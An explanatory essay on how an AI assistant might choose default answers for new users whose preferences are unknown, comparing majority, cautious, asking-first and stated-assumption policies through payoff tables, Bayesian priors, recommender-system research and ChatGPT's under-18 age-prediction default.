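# How an AI assistant should treat a new user whose preferences it does not yet know

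## What a first request leaves open

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests written in ordinary language. Most requests have many correct answers, and people differ in whether they want one that is long or short, technical or plain, warm or brisk. The assistant may have earlier conversations to go by with a regular user, but it has none with a new user and still has to reply. Designers of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, call this situation cold start. The assistant's default is what it does when the user has expressed no preference on a matter. Its default policy is the rule that determines, for every new user, whether to answer, how, and whether to ask first.

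*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two strangers who ask an assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist, who wants clinical precision, anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols. The other is a patient with no medical background, who wants a few simple steps in plain language. The best answer for either one hinders the other, and neither volunteers who they are because the question looks complete to them.

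### What the assistant has to go on

The wording of the request is some evidence of whether the user is a clinician or a patient. A clinician might write "treat" about someone else's back, while a patient may be likelier to write "my back hurts", but plenty of patients write "treat" too. The language it is written in hints at a country and a health system, but hardly at all at training. The assistant may also have instructions from the operator, the company that built a product on the model, explaining what the product is for. Those instructions nearly settle the question if the operator sells software to physical therapy clinics, but they help very little if the product is a general chat application.

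The request leaves open whether the answer should run to three lines or two pages, and whether it should name muscles and grade the evidence. The right tone is also unclear, since reassurance may help a frightened patient but waste a therapist's time. The assistant can recommend one school of treatment or lay out several. It also has to decide how far to go beyond the literal question, such as whether to list the symptoms that call for a doctor, offer a week's exercise plan, or ask how long the pain has lasted.

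Every answer makes these choices, because any text has some length and tone. OpenAI (2025) made this point in the April 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. A user who asks for code may want a full explanation or just something that runs, and without further context the assistant has to pick. Only an explicit instruction could override some of the defaults in that edition. Contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history could also override others, which OpenAI called guidelines. For example, a user who asked for a realistic pirate implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

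OpenAI has since moved further from written style rules. In October 2026 it retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The back-pain question is such a situation. With fewer written defaults, the model has to infer more, and a first request gives it little evidence.

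### The preference profile

To study the problem, researchers need a way to record what a user wants. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assistants that must discover preferences by asking, uses a preference profile. This is a list of the attributes that matter to the user in a given task, with the value the user wants for each and a weight for its importance. The weights add up to 1. The therapist's profile might contain technical vocabulary (high, weight 0.7) and cited evidence (plenty, weight 0.3). The patient's might contain technical vocabulary (low, weight 0.5) and reassurance (high, weight 0.5).

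These lists are short compared with what an assistant could vary. Li and colleagues work with 20 to 25 attributes and make only some of them relevant to any one person and problem. In the harder version of Bose and colleagues' benchmark, each task has 20 to 30 attributes, and the average user cares about two to four. Most of what the assistant might adjust therefore makes no difference to a given user, but the assistant does not know which attributes matter. People also find this hard to judge. When Li and colleagues had three annotators mark attributes as relevant or irrelevant in 20 scenarios, the annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is full agreement).

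### Why the problem comes back

Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that cold start ends after the first few conversations. Their imaginary user, Alice, asks the same medical question twice. She wants technical terms when she is studying for an exam, but plain words when she is having a medical emergency. An assistant that had stored "Alice likes jargon" would use technical terms in the emergency, when a suitable answer matters most. Similarly, a physical therapist who has just hurt their own back may want the answer a patient would get.

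Bose and colleagues note that cold start recurs even for users with extensive history, whenever the preferences that matter for a task lie outside what earlier conversations covered. After six months of drafting the therapist's clinical notes, the assistant will know how the therapist likes a sentence about the lumbar spine to be written, but almost nothing about how many jokes the therapist wants in a wedding speech.

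An AI assistant writes each answer afresh, and the attributes that matter change with the task. Analogies, for example, may be important in a physics explanation and irrelevant in a tenancy agreement. A film recommender has a fixed catalogue, so every user's ratings refer to the same titles. Once someone has rated a few films, the service can predict their remaining ratings from people whose tastes have matched so far, a method called collaborative filtering. It can also show twenty titles and let the viewer pick, whereas an assistant usually gives one answer.

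The assistant has a large advantage over recommenders because it can ask about anything, in words, and understand replies its designers didn't foresee. The difference is partly one of degree, since some recommenders also choose a few items for a newcomer to rate. Finding out preferences by asking is called elicitation.

### Guessing about a stranger

Before a new user types anything, the assistant's best guess about their preferences is the population prior, which is the distribution of preferences among all users. If 20 of every 100 people who ask about lower back pain are experts and the rest are lay people, the prior probability that a given asker is an expert is 20%.

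The posterior is the same guess after the assistant accounts for what this user has said or done. Suppose that half of the experts write "lumbar" in their question and only one lay person in twenty does. If 20 of 100 askers are experts, 10 experts and 4 lay people will use the word. The assistant can therefore raise its guess that someone who uses it is an expert from 20% to 10/14, or about 71%, without asking a question. It can update on the reply to a question in the same way, and Bose and colleagues base their method on choosing the questions that shift the guess most.

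A default policy says what to do with such a guess. Four policies cover most of the ground:

- **Answer as most users would want.** The assistant gives everyone the plain advice that suits the lay majority.
- **Stay cautious and neutral.** It assumes as little as it can about the asker and writes something acceptable to patient and therapist alike.
- **Ask first.** It finds out whether the asker is a clinician before it answers.
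- **Answer on a stated assumption and adjust.** It gives the plain advice, mentions that it has assumed a reader without medical training, and rewrites the answer if the reader objects.

A small table of payoffs can help compare the policies. An answer matched to the asker is worth 1 and a mismatched one 0. The cautious policy is represented by an exhaustive answer, which serves several kinds of user at once but is longer or less sharp, and is worth 0.7 to anyone. Asking first leads to a matched answer but takes some of the user's time and patience, a loss written as *c* in the table. These numbers are invented only to show how the comparison works.

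| What the assistant does | Lay asker (80%) | Expert asker (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the plain answer | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gives the exhaustive answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Asks first, then matches | 1 − *c* | 1 − *c* | 0.9 if *c* = 0.1 |

Each average weights the payoffs by how common each kind of asker is. The plain answer averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The exhaustive answer yields 0.7 for every asker, and asking a question yields 0.9 because the question lowers the payoff by 0.1. Asking therefore has the highest average on these figures, but it would fall below the plain answer if the question lowered the payoff by 0.25. The table has no row for answering on a stated assumption, because its average depends on how many therapists object and how much the useless first answer lowers their payoff.

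Another way to measure these outcomes is regret, the gap between what a user got and the best they could have got if the assistant had known their preferences. Here the best is always 1, so average regret is 0.2 for the plain answer, 0.3 for the exhaustive one and 0.1 for asking. Though average regret is lower for the plain answer than for the exhaustive one, all of it falls on therapists, who lose the full 1. Under the exhaustive answer, patients and therapists each lose 0.3.

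Value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. If the assistant knew who was asking, its average would rise from the plain answer's 0.8 to 1, so that knowledge is worth 0.2. If the request includes the word "lumbar", the probability that the asker is an expert is 71%. The plain answer then averages only 0.29, while a clinical answer averages 0.71, about the same as the exhaustive one.

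### The share of oracle

Real answers have no preset payoffs of 0 and 1, so experiments need another way to score them. Li and colleagues have a language model grade an answer out of 5 on each attribute in the user's profile, then take a weighted sum of the grades. They can do this because a language model simulates each user, and the experimenters have that user's full profile.

A raw grade is hard to interpret alone, since some tasks are easy to answer acceptably without knowing the reader. So both research groups compare it with two other answers to the same request. A generic answer is one that the model writes with no attempt to fit any particular user. An oracle answer is one that it writes with the full profile in front of it. The share of oracle is the part of the distance between them that a method covers:

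$$\text{share of oracle} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{generic}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{generic}}}$$

The therapist gives technical vocabulary a weight of 0.7 and evidence a weight of 0.3. If the generic answer earns grades of 2 and 4, its weighted score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6, while an oracle answer that earns 5 on both scores 5. An assistant that asks a question or two and then earns 4 on both has a share of oracle of (4 − 2.6) / (5 − 2.6), or about 58%. If it misreads the therapist's reply and earns 2 on both, its share is −25%, which is worse than giving the generic answer. When Li and colleagues told 21 models to elicit preferences before answering, on ten tasks each, 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task came out below zero.

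A score of 0 on this scale means an answer written with no reader in mind, which may be quite good, whereas a 0 in the payoff table means an answer of no use to its reader. A score of 100 means what a given model can do with full knowledge, which need not be perfect. So a model that writes poorly can score 90 and still please the user less than a model that writes well and scores 60.

### One default, a choice, or a personal default

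An employer faces a similar problem when it has to decide what happens to the pension contributions of a new employee who has filled in no form. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, describes three ways to handle such cases. An impersonal default treats everyone alike unless they opt out, which for the back-pain question means giving everyone the same plain answer. Active choosing makes people decide for themselves, which resembles asking the user first. A personalised default starts each person from the setting that seems to suit them, based on their past choices or on people like them. Here, that means fitting the answer to a guess about this user.

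Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, judges all three by their decision costs plus their error costs. In the payoff table, *c* is a decision cost, and the plain answer's average loss of 0.2 is an error cost. The 0.3 lost to the exhaustive answer is partly a hidden decision cost, because the reader has to search a long text for the part that applies to them.

From this test he draws four propositions:

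- An impersonal default beats active choosing when the matter is confusing and unfamiliar, people would rather not choose, and they do not differ in any way that matters.
- Active choosing beats an impersonal default when the designer lacks information, the matter is familiar, people like to choose, and they do differ.
- Where people differ, a personalised default beats an impersonal one.
- An accurate personalised default also has significant advantages over active choosing, provided that people can opt out and can trust whoever sets it.

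People who ask the back-pain question differ, and the designer knows little about them, which favours asking about their preferences. But back pain is unfamiliar to the patient, which favours a default. Much then depends on what the assistant asks. Anyone can say whether they are a clinician, but a patient may have no idea how much anatomical detail they want. Sunstein's warning that active choosing can increase errors in technical matters applies directly to that second question. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) adds that insisting on a choice from people who would rather not make one can itself be paternalistic. An assistant that withholds all advice until the patient has answered its questions is insisting in this way.

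Personalised defaults could help, but an assistant has little of the information it needs to set them for a new user. Sunstein thinks they are "the wave of the future". His 2012 draft says they have almost all the advantages of active choosing, which the abstract of the published article, *Deciding by Default*, changes to "most (not all)". One disadvantage is that people don't learn by choosing, but the lack of information is more serious for a new user. Sunstein observes that spouses and close friends use personalised defaults all the time, while strangers fall back on impersonal ones, "which may cause trouble". Sometimes there is no track record, "at least at the beginning", and a personalised default may then be impossible. An assistant handling a first request is in the stranger's position, except for what it can infer from a word like "lumbar".

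The pension comparison has limits. People often leave a pension default alone for years, whereas someone who dislikes an assistant's answer can say so in the next message, though they may not. Contract theory's penalty default relies on people speaking up, because the designer picks it to prompt the better-informed party to reveal what they want. A plain answer that openly assumes a lay reader has a somewhat similar effect on the therapist.

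If everybody must get the same default, Sunstein would choose what most people would want if they were adequately informed. But if 55% of people slightly prefer one rule and 45% strongly prefer another, he thinks the designer should probably pick the minority's rule, because the majority would hardly mind. In the payoff table the stakes are equal, so the plain answer, which the lay majority prefers, is the better default. But suppose patients could get 0.8 from the clinical answer by looking up the hard words, while therapists still got nothing from the plain one. The clinical answer would then average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84, against 0.8 for the plain answer, so it would be the better default even though only a fifth of askers prefer it.

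## The case for answering as most users would want

The defaults worked out for the back-pain question all followed one rule: give the answer with the highest average payoff over everyone who might be asking. In symbols, the assistant gives the answer

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\,[\,U(a,\theta)\,]$$

where θ is a user's preferences, *P* is the population prior, and *U*(*a*, θ) is what answer *a* is worth to that user. "What most users would want" is shorthand for this, and accurate when the stakes are similar for everyone.

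The assistant can't tell apart two new users who send the same message, so it can't give each of them the answer that suits them. It can only settle on one answer to that message or pick at random among several, and picking at random doesn't help. Suppose 80% of askers are lay people who want the plain answer and 20% are experts who want the clinical one. If the assistant tries to be fair to the experts by giving one asker in five, chosen at random, the clinical answer, lay askers get the right answer 80% of the time and experts 20% of the time. The share of askers who get the right answer is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.8 if everyone gets the plain answer.

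The policy also requires no effort from users, who don't have to read a question or find a setting. In tests with simulated users, Bose and colleagues found that answers written for average preferences, without asking any questions, reached 72 to 82% of the score possible when preferences are known. "Most users" here means most of the people who would send this particular message, which is why the word "lumbar" made such a difference. Anthropic similarly suggests that its Claude models imagine everyone who might plausibly have sent a given message.

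### Popular films for new viewers

Designers of recommender systems have long worked this way. Their simplest approach is to show newcomers whatever is popular, which *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes as a very common strategy for cold start. The survey notes that Netflix mixes some unpersonalised popularity even into its personal rankings. Newcomers can also rate popular films, because they have probably seen them, but most people like these films, so the ratings reveal little about anyone's taste. Other methods use more information. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025) surveys 220 papers on recommending with little or no history. The early methods used descriptions, such as a film's genre or a user's profile. Later ones added networks of related users and items, then data from other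 services, and most recently the general knowledge in language models.

A more sophisticated recommendation method has to outperform simply suggesting popular items to be worth using, and this is hard. *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* reports that a naive method with no personalisation can outperform some common approaches and almost match sophisticated ones. Researchers may even have underrated the popularity baseline. Ji, Sun and Zhang (2020), in *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems*, found that 12 conference papers and six software toolkits usually defined popularity as a count of all ratings in the training data, including ratings for films that came out after the user had left. When Ji and colleagues counted only the ratings from the month before each user's last visit, the share of users whose last film was among the top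 five suggestions rose from 3.0% to 5.3% on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. An assistant's prior about what most users want could likewise be out of date if it were based on what people wanted from chatbots two years earlier.

Ji and colleagues also found that recommending popular films worked best for the people who had rated the fewest films, as expected if the argument is right. But the evidence is indirect, because MovieLens leaves out anyone with fewer than 20 ratings, so none of these people were true newcomers.

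*Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii, 2026) reports tests on users with no ratings, 500 at a time. A list of the ten most popular films included at least one the user liked in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for a system that ranked films with a small neural language model. This result is weaker than it looks, because ten random films reached 2.3%, and a system that does worse than random picks has something wrong with it. The paper mostly attributes the failure to the system's first stage, which drew up a shortlist of 200 films and missed 89% of the ones users liked.

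*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) calls for similar caution. It reports that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural recommenders that could be reproduced. Those simple methods, such as finding users with similar ratings, were still personalised, so the result is evidence against needless complexity but doesn't support treating everyone the same.

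Film data also make popularity look like a better guide than it is, because people can rate only what they have watched, and they mostly watch popular films. A 26.8% success rate means that nearly three in four users found nothing they liked among ten films. Recommending what is popular may be the best policy available for a new user and still be a poor one, and an assistant usually has only one answer to offer instead of ten.

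### How the prior gives way

A population default can change once a user has shown what they want. Hierarchical Bayesian estimation is a way to work out how quickly it should change. It models both how preferences vary between users and how observations of any one user vary around that user's preference.

Suppose that users want answers of 300 words on average, and that preferred lengths vary from user to user with a standard deviation of 100 words. The assistant can't observe a user's preferred length directly. A user may ask it to cut one answer to 150 words and expand another to 700, but part of that difference comes from the questions. Suppose the questions add noise with a standard deviation of 200 words to each observation.

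Averaging over *n* observations reduces the noise. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, falls from 40,000 to 40,000/*n*. The variance between users is 10,000. The weight that the user's own average deserves is the between-user variance as a share of the total:

$$w = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000 + 40{,}000/n} = \frac{n}{n+4}$$

The estimate is *w* times the user's average plus (1 − *w*) times 300. For a user whose observations average 600 words, it changes as follows:

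| Observations | Weight on the user's average | Estimated preference | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 words | 100 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 360 words | 89 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 450 words | 71 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 540 words | 45 |

With no observations, the estimate is the population average, so the default policy is the first step of the method. The 4 in the formula is the noise variance divided by the between-user variance, so the prior counts as much as four observations. If the spread between users were 200 words, the prior would count as much as one observation, and a single 600-word observation would move the estimate to 450 words. If all users wanted the same length, no observation should move the estimate.

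A designer can estimate how much preferences vary between users by taking the variance of earlier users' averages and subtracting the part that noise alone would produce. The method adapts slowly to users with unusual preferences. Only about one user in 700 would want 600 words or more, and for someone who wants 600, the estimate is still 150 words too low after four observations.

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested the same kind of weighting on 1,394 people who had scored language models' answers from 0 to 100. Because some people score more generously than others, Raj estimated how each person used the scale, then predicted scores that had not been used in the estimate. The typical error was 25.5 points with one scale for everybody, 23.7 with a scale fitted only to the person's own ratings, and 23.3 with a blend of the two. The blend beat the purely individual fit for 77% of people. Each person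 had given at least six ratings, which helps explain why individual data already did better than the population scale. The correction changes the predicted scores but not which of two answers a person is predicted to prefer, so the result is stronger evidence for the weighting than for the claim that anyone would get better answers.

*Can Population-based Engagement Improve Personalisation?* (2022) found that adding a population estimate improved the accuracy of the first prediction of whether a learner would engage with some material. The paper proposes giving that estimate less weight as the system learns more about the person.

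### Getting a prior from a language model

This assumes the designer knows the 300 and the 100, but the maker of a new product has no earlier users to measure. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gets the first guess from a language model instead, since such models contain a lot of general knowledge about how people choose.

Their method predicts which of a few options a person will pick, for example a train, a car or a proposed magnetic railway. Each attribute of an option, such as price or travel time, has a coefficient that says how much it adds to or takes from the option's utility. If option *j* has total utility *u<sub>j</sub>*, the probability that the person picks it is

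$$P(j) = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_l e^{u_l}}$$

A language model would struggle to state the coefficients directly because utility has no natural unit, so Arcanjo and colleagues ask it for trade-offs in money. They describe the choice and, optionally, the traveller's age, income and reason for travelling, then ask how many Swiss francs this person would pay to save an hour. If the reply is 30 francs, a minute is worth half a franc. With the coefficient for each franc of cost set at −1, the coefficient for each minute is −0.5, so a route that takes 20 minutes longer has to be 10 francs cheaper to be equally attractive. For credit cards, the public data disguise the amounts, so the model instead rates each feature from −100 to +100.

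The researchers rescale the coefficients to make them comparable, then centre a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 1 on each. They update these priors with Bayes' rule after every choice the person makes, much as in the word-length example. They use Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, and call it once per person.

The seven test datasets contain real people's choices. Six come from surveys with hypothetical options, and the London dataset records actual trips. The researchers set aside 100 people from each dataset and predicted their choices without first seeing any of those choices. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The uninformed prior includes no assumptions about which attributes people like. The population model is a hierarchical model fitted to the choices of everyone else in the dataset. The population model and Agentic-Priors were also given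 some facts about each person.

| Choice | People in dataset | Uninformed prior | Agentic-Priors | Population model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel between Swiss cities | 1,191 | 25.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| Trips in London | 1,304 | 21.6 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| New cars, US | 384 | 33.6 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 448 | 36.3 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Petrol or electric car, US | 983 | 48.5 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 1,291 | 35.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
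| Credit cards | 946 | 51.0 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

The language model's prior was more accurate than the uninformed one on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains are somewhat inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on both travel datasets. Compared with guessing, the gains there are about 28 and 37 points. Asking the same model to predict the choices directly was up to 18 points less accurate than using its prior, and never significantly better. AutoElicit, an earlier method for getting priors from language models, did worse than this prior on three datasets and better on one, with no clear difference on the other three.

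Facts about the individual clearly improved the model's accuracy on only two of the six datasets, travel and beer. On the other four, the model was slightly more accurate when given only the subject of the choice, though the difference was significant only for credit cards. This fits the case for a population default, since much of the model's knowledge applied to anyone facing that choice.

Real population data were still better, by 6 to 17 points, although the gap for beer was not statistically significant. The researchers fitted the population model to smaller and smaller surveys to see how many people's data the language model could replace. On log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, the language model's prior did as well as a survey of between 6 and 38 people. On accuracy, it matched a survey of about six people at most, except for beer, where it matched one of about 65. Once a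 few dozen users have told a company what they want, it therefore has little need for a language model's guess.

The population data mainly improved the centre of the prior. When Arcanjo and colleagues gave the language model's prior the spread measured in the population, its accuracy before a person's first choice changed by at most 2 points. After that, the measured spread helped the prior adapt faster to the person's choices on six of the seven datasets.

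Language models estimated their own uncertainty poorly. On the Swiss data, the researchers had to widen the model's stated ranges about 16-fold before the prior updated as fast as one with the fixed spread. In the word-length example, a spread of 100/16 words instead of 100 would make the weight on the user's average *n*/(*n* + 1,024). After sixteen observations averaging 600 words, the estimate would still be about 305, barely different from the default. A designer can use a language model's best guess about what people want, but should set the spread some other way.

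These experiments also differ from the problem an assistant faces. Choosing a car from three listed models is a narrower matter than wanting a certain tone, and a language model that can estimate the monetary value people place on an hour's travel may be worse at predicting how much detail a stranger wants in an answer about back pain.

### When the average suits nobody

The main objection to a population default is that the average user may not exist. Bose and colleagues themselves warn that a response written for average preferences fails people who deviate from them. Suppose that half of users want 100 words and half want 900. A response of average length, 500 words, would be five times as long as the first group wants and just over half as long as the second group wants.

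The rule picks the answer with the highest average value to users, which can differ from the answer that matches their average preference. Suppose half of users want 100 words and half want 900, and an answer is worth 1 to a user if it is within 150 words of what they want, and 0 otherwise. A 500-word answer matches the average preference but is worth 0 to everyone, while a 100-word or 900-word answer is worth 0.5 on average. If 60% of users preferred the short answer, it would average 0.6 and be the right default.

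The 500-word answer is best under some measures of loss. If the loss is the square of the number of words by which an answer misses the user's preferred length, a 500-word answer gives every user a loss of 400² = 160,000. A 100-word answer gives no loss to the half who want 100 words and a loss of 800² = 640,000 to the half who want 900, an average of 320,000. If the loss is just the number of words by which the answer misses, every length from 100 to 900 has the same average loss of 400. Whether a compromise is sensible therefore depends on how much more users mind a large miss than a small one, which a designer can't learn from a list of preferred lengths.

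Learning about a user can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the first observation of a new user's preference is 300 words, with the same noise as before. A designer who has summarised the population as one bell curve, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 400, will estimate that the user wants 340 words. A designer who has recorded the two groups will conclude that there is a 98% chance the user wants 100.

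*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) provides some evidence on how much a common default helps when users prefer different answer styles. Language models played students who differed in how they liked to learn. For each question, a tutor showed two answers in different styles, and the student picked one. The six available styles included proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. Showing everyone the pair of styles that had worked best for an earlier group removed only 5 to 22% of the avoidable regret from showing random pairs, across three groups of new students. The best pair for each student, chosen with hindsight, removed 66 to 76%.

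One scale is measured from random pairs and the other from a generic answer, so this result is not directly comparable with the 72 to 82% that Bose and colleagues found, though it looks much worse for population defaults. The tutor's default was also a weak version of the policy, because it used the same fixed pair whether the question asked for a definition or a calculation. Bose and colleagues used the average preferences for each task.

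Starting each student from the estimated population average had mixed results. In one group, a method that did this removed 23% of the avoidable regret, compared with 30% for learning about each student from scratch. In the other two groups, it removed 37% and 38%, compared with 27% and 28%. Puech and colleagues removed 44 to 48% with a method that keeps the whole distribution of earlier students. It picks the pair with the lowest regret averaged over that distribution, allowing for what the student's choice will reveal.

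The spread of the distribution mattered most. Reducing the distribution to a single narrow type raised avoidable regret by 9 to 30% in the three groups. For the students used for development, one broad bell curve did as well as a mixture of several types, even though those students came from only eight fixed profiles. If real students resemble the simulated ones, a designer may therefore get most of the benefit from knowing how much people differ, without identifying every type.

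When users split evenly, half of them get the wrong length whichever one the assistant picks as its default, even if it uses the whole distribution to choose. With a 60:40 split, the same 40% get the wrong length every time. Knowing which group a user belongs to would be worth 0.5 with an even split, compared with 0.2 in the back-pain example.

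## The case for a cautious, neutral answer

An assistant that defaults to what most users prefer fails the same minority every time. A cautious assistant gives the majority a slightly worse answer so that nobody gets a bad one. People tend to call such an answer "neutral", but the word covers several kinds of answer, and the arguments for some are better than for others.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

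The most familiar neutral answer is the generic one, which leaves out whatever only some readers want. If a user asks about lower back pain, the assistant writes a few moderate paragraphs in ordinary English, much like a leaflet in a waiting room. An exhaustive answer would include what the generic one omits, perhaps with simple steps at the top and graded evidence underneath.

Neutrality can also mean not taking sides on a contested issue, such as gun control, when the assistant doesn't know where the user stands. An assistant that edits files or sends email can prefer actions the user can undo. If told to clear out a folder, it can archive the old drafts instead of deleting them.

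The same argument supports all of these: a wrong guess about a person may cost more than a bland answer. Suppose a right guess is worth 1, a bland answer is worth *b*, and a wrong guess does harm worth −*L*. If the assistant guesses right with probability *p*, guessing is better on average only when

$$p > \frac{b + L}{1 + L}$$

In the payoff table, the exhaustive answer has a value of *b* = 0.7. If a wrong guess is useless but harmless (*L* = 0), the assistant should guess when it is more than 70% sure. If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good (*L* = 1), it should be more than 85% sure. If the harm is five times as large as the good (*L* = 5), it should be more than 95% sure.

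*L* is small for most written answers. A patient who gets too much anatomy can say so, and has lost only a minute. Caution matters more when the mistake outlasts the conversation, as when the assistant deletes a draft or reveals the ending of a film the user hasn't seen. But waiting can also be irreversible. If the assistant holds off booking a cheap ticket until the user confirms, the sale may end first.

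### Minimax regret

That calculation needs a value for *p*, and the designer of a new product may not have one worth trusting. Minimax regret, a rule usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, does without it. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, apply the rule to software that must make a choice for someone whose preferences it doesn't fully know. The software knows only that the user's preferences θ lie somewhere in a set *C*. In symbols, the regret of an answer *a* is

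$$R(a,\theta) = \max_{a'} U(a',\theta) - U(a,\theta)$$

The designer finds the largest regret each answer could cause for any θ in *C*, then picks the answer with the smallest maximum. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes this as the choice one would regret least if an adversary picked the user's preferences.

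For the back-pain question, with asking again costing *c*, the regrets are:

| What the assistant does | Lay asker | Expert asker | Largest regret | Average regret (80% lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the plain answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Gives the clinical answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Gives the exhaustive answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Asks first, then matches | *c* | *c* | *c* | *c* |

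If the assistant can't ask, or if *c* is above 0.3, minimax regret favours the exhaustive answer and expected value favours the plain one. If it can ask and *c* is below 0.2, both rules favour asking. Between 0.2 and 0.3, minimax regret still favours asking, but expected value favours the plain answer. The rules disagree only because the population is lopsided. If neither lay people nor experts made up more than 70% of askers, the two rules would always agree in this example.

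Minimax regret would recommend the exhaustive answer even if 99% of askers were lay people, which is hard to defend. It also makes no use of hints. The word "lumbar" makes it much more likely that the asker is an expert, but some lay people use it too, so the largest regrets do not change. Only evidence that rules out a kind of user can change them, and a first message seldom does that.

The result also depends heavily on which users the designer considers. Suppose one user in ten thousand is in too much pain to read more than three lines. The exhaustive answer is worth 0 to this person and the plain one is worth 1. Including this rare user raises the largest regret for the exhaustive answer to 1, the same as for the plain answer, which removes the whole case for the exhaustive answer.

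A designer who knows the population but thinks one large loss is worse than several small ones can take a middle course by squaring each regret before averaging. This gives 0.3² = 0.09 for the exhaustive answer and 0.2 × 1² = 0.2 for the plain one. The exhaustive answer is then the better default unless more than about 91% of askers are lay people. This method seems closer to what most people mean by caution, since it gives extra weight to the therapist who gets nothing but still accounts for how many therapists there are.

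Boutilier and colleagues intend minimax regret for cases where no probability distribution over the user's preferences is available. If the smallest achievable maximum regret is still too high, they say the software should question the user. Each reply can only shrink the set of possible preferences, so minimax regret never rises.

Wang and Boutilier found that choosing questions by their worst case often stalls, because every available question has some possible reply that leaves the regret unchanged. The method that did best in their experiments weights each reply by how likely it is, even though the designers had set out to avoid probabilities. An assistant's maker has less need to avoid them than Boutilier and colleagues assumed, since data from a few dozen users already make a usable prior.

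### ChatGPT's under-18 default

ChatGPT's treatment of users who may be children is the clearest deployed case of a protective default. OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it was working on a way to tell whether a user is under 18. If OpenAI was not confident about a user's age or had incomplete information, it would use the under-18 version and give adults ways to prove their age. OpenAI said it puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers.

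The rollout followed in January 2026. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI's model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. The protections reduce exposure to graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things. Since August 2026 they have been part of ChatGPT for Teens, which also has study tools and extra controls for parents (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Adults placed in this version by mistake can verify their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or a government ID. OpenAI then stops predicting their age, according to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

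Expected value alone can justify a default like this. Suppose that treating a teenager as an adult is 20 times as bad as treating an adult as a teenager, and that *q* is the probability that the user is a teenager. The expected harm is then 20*q* for the adult version and 1 − *q* for the teen version, so the teen version is better whenever *q* is above 1/21, or about 5%. The teen version can therefore be the right default even for a group in which 19 out of 20 people are adults. Those adults will be annoyed, but their annoyance doesn't show that the policy is wrong.

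A preference for reversible mistakes also supports caution. An adult can get out of the teen version, but nobody can undo what a 14-year-old has already read. Getting out requires proof of age, though, which some adults don't want to give. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported complaints on Reddit and X from free and paying users who unexpectedly had to prove that they were adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes a Reddit user who would rather cancel the subscription than supply a selfie. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or the ID, and that Persona deletes them within seven days. The complaints show that the errors happen and that some people mind them a great deal, but not how many adults are affected.

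The system also mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that Keegan cites in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media for families, describes a test in September 2026. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote like young adolescents in about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They mentioned locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. They also said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

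A week may be too short for a model that looks at patterns over time, but these were new accounts with little history, which the safer default was supposed to cover. In practice, OpenAI seems to have believed new users by default when they claimed to be adults. It may have good reasons, since sending every new adult to Persona would be expensive and unpopular, but this differs from defaulting to the under-18 version whenever there is doubt.

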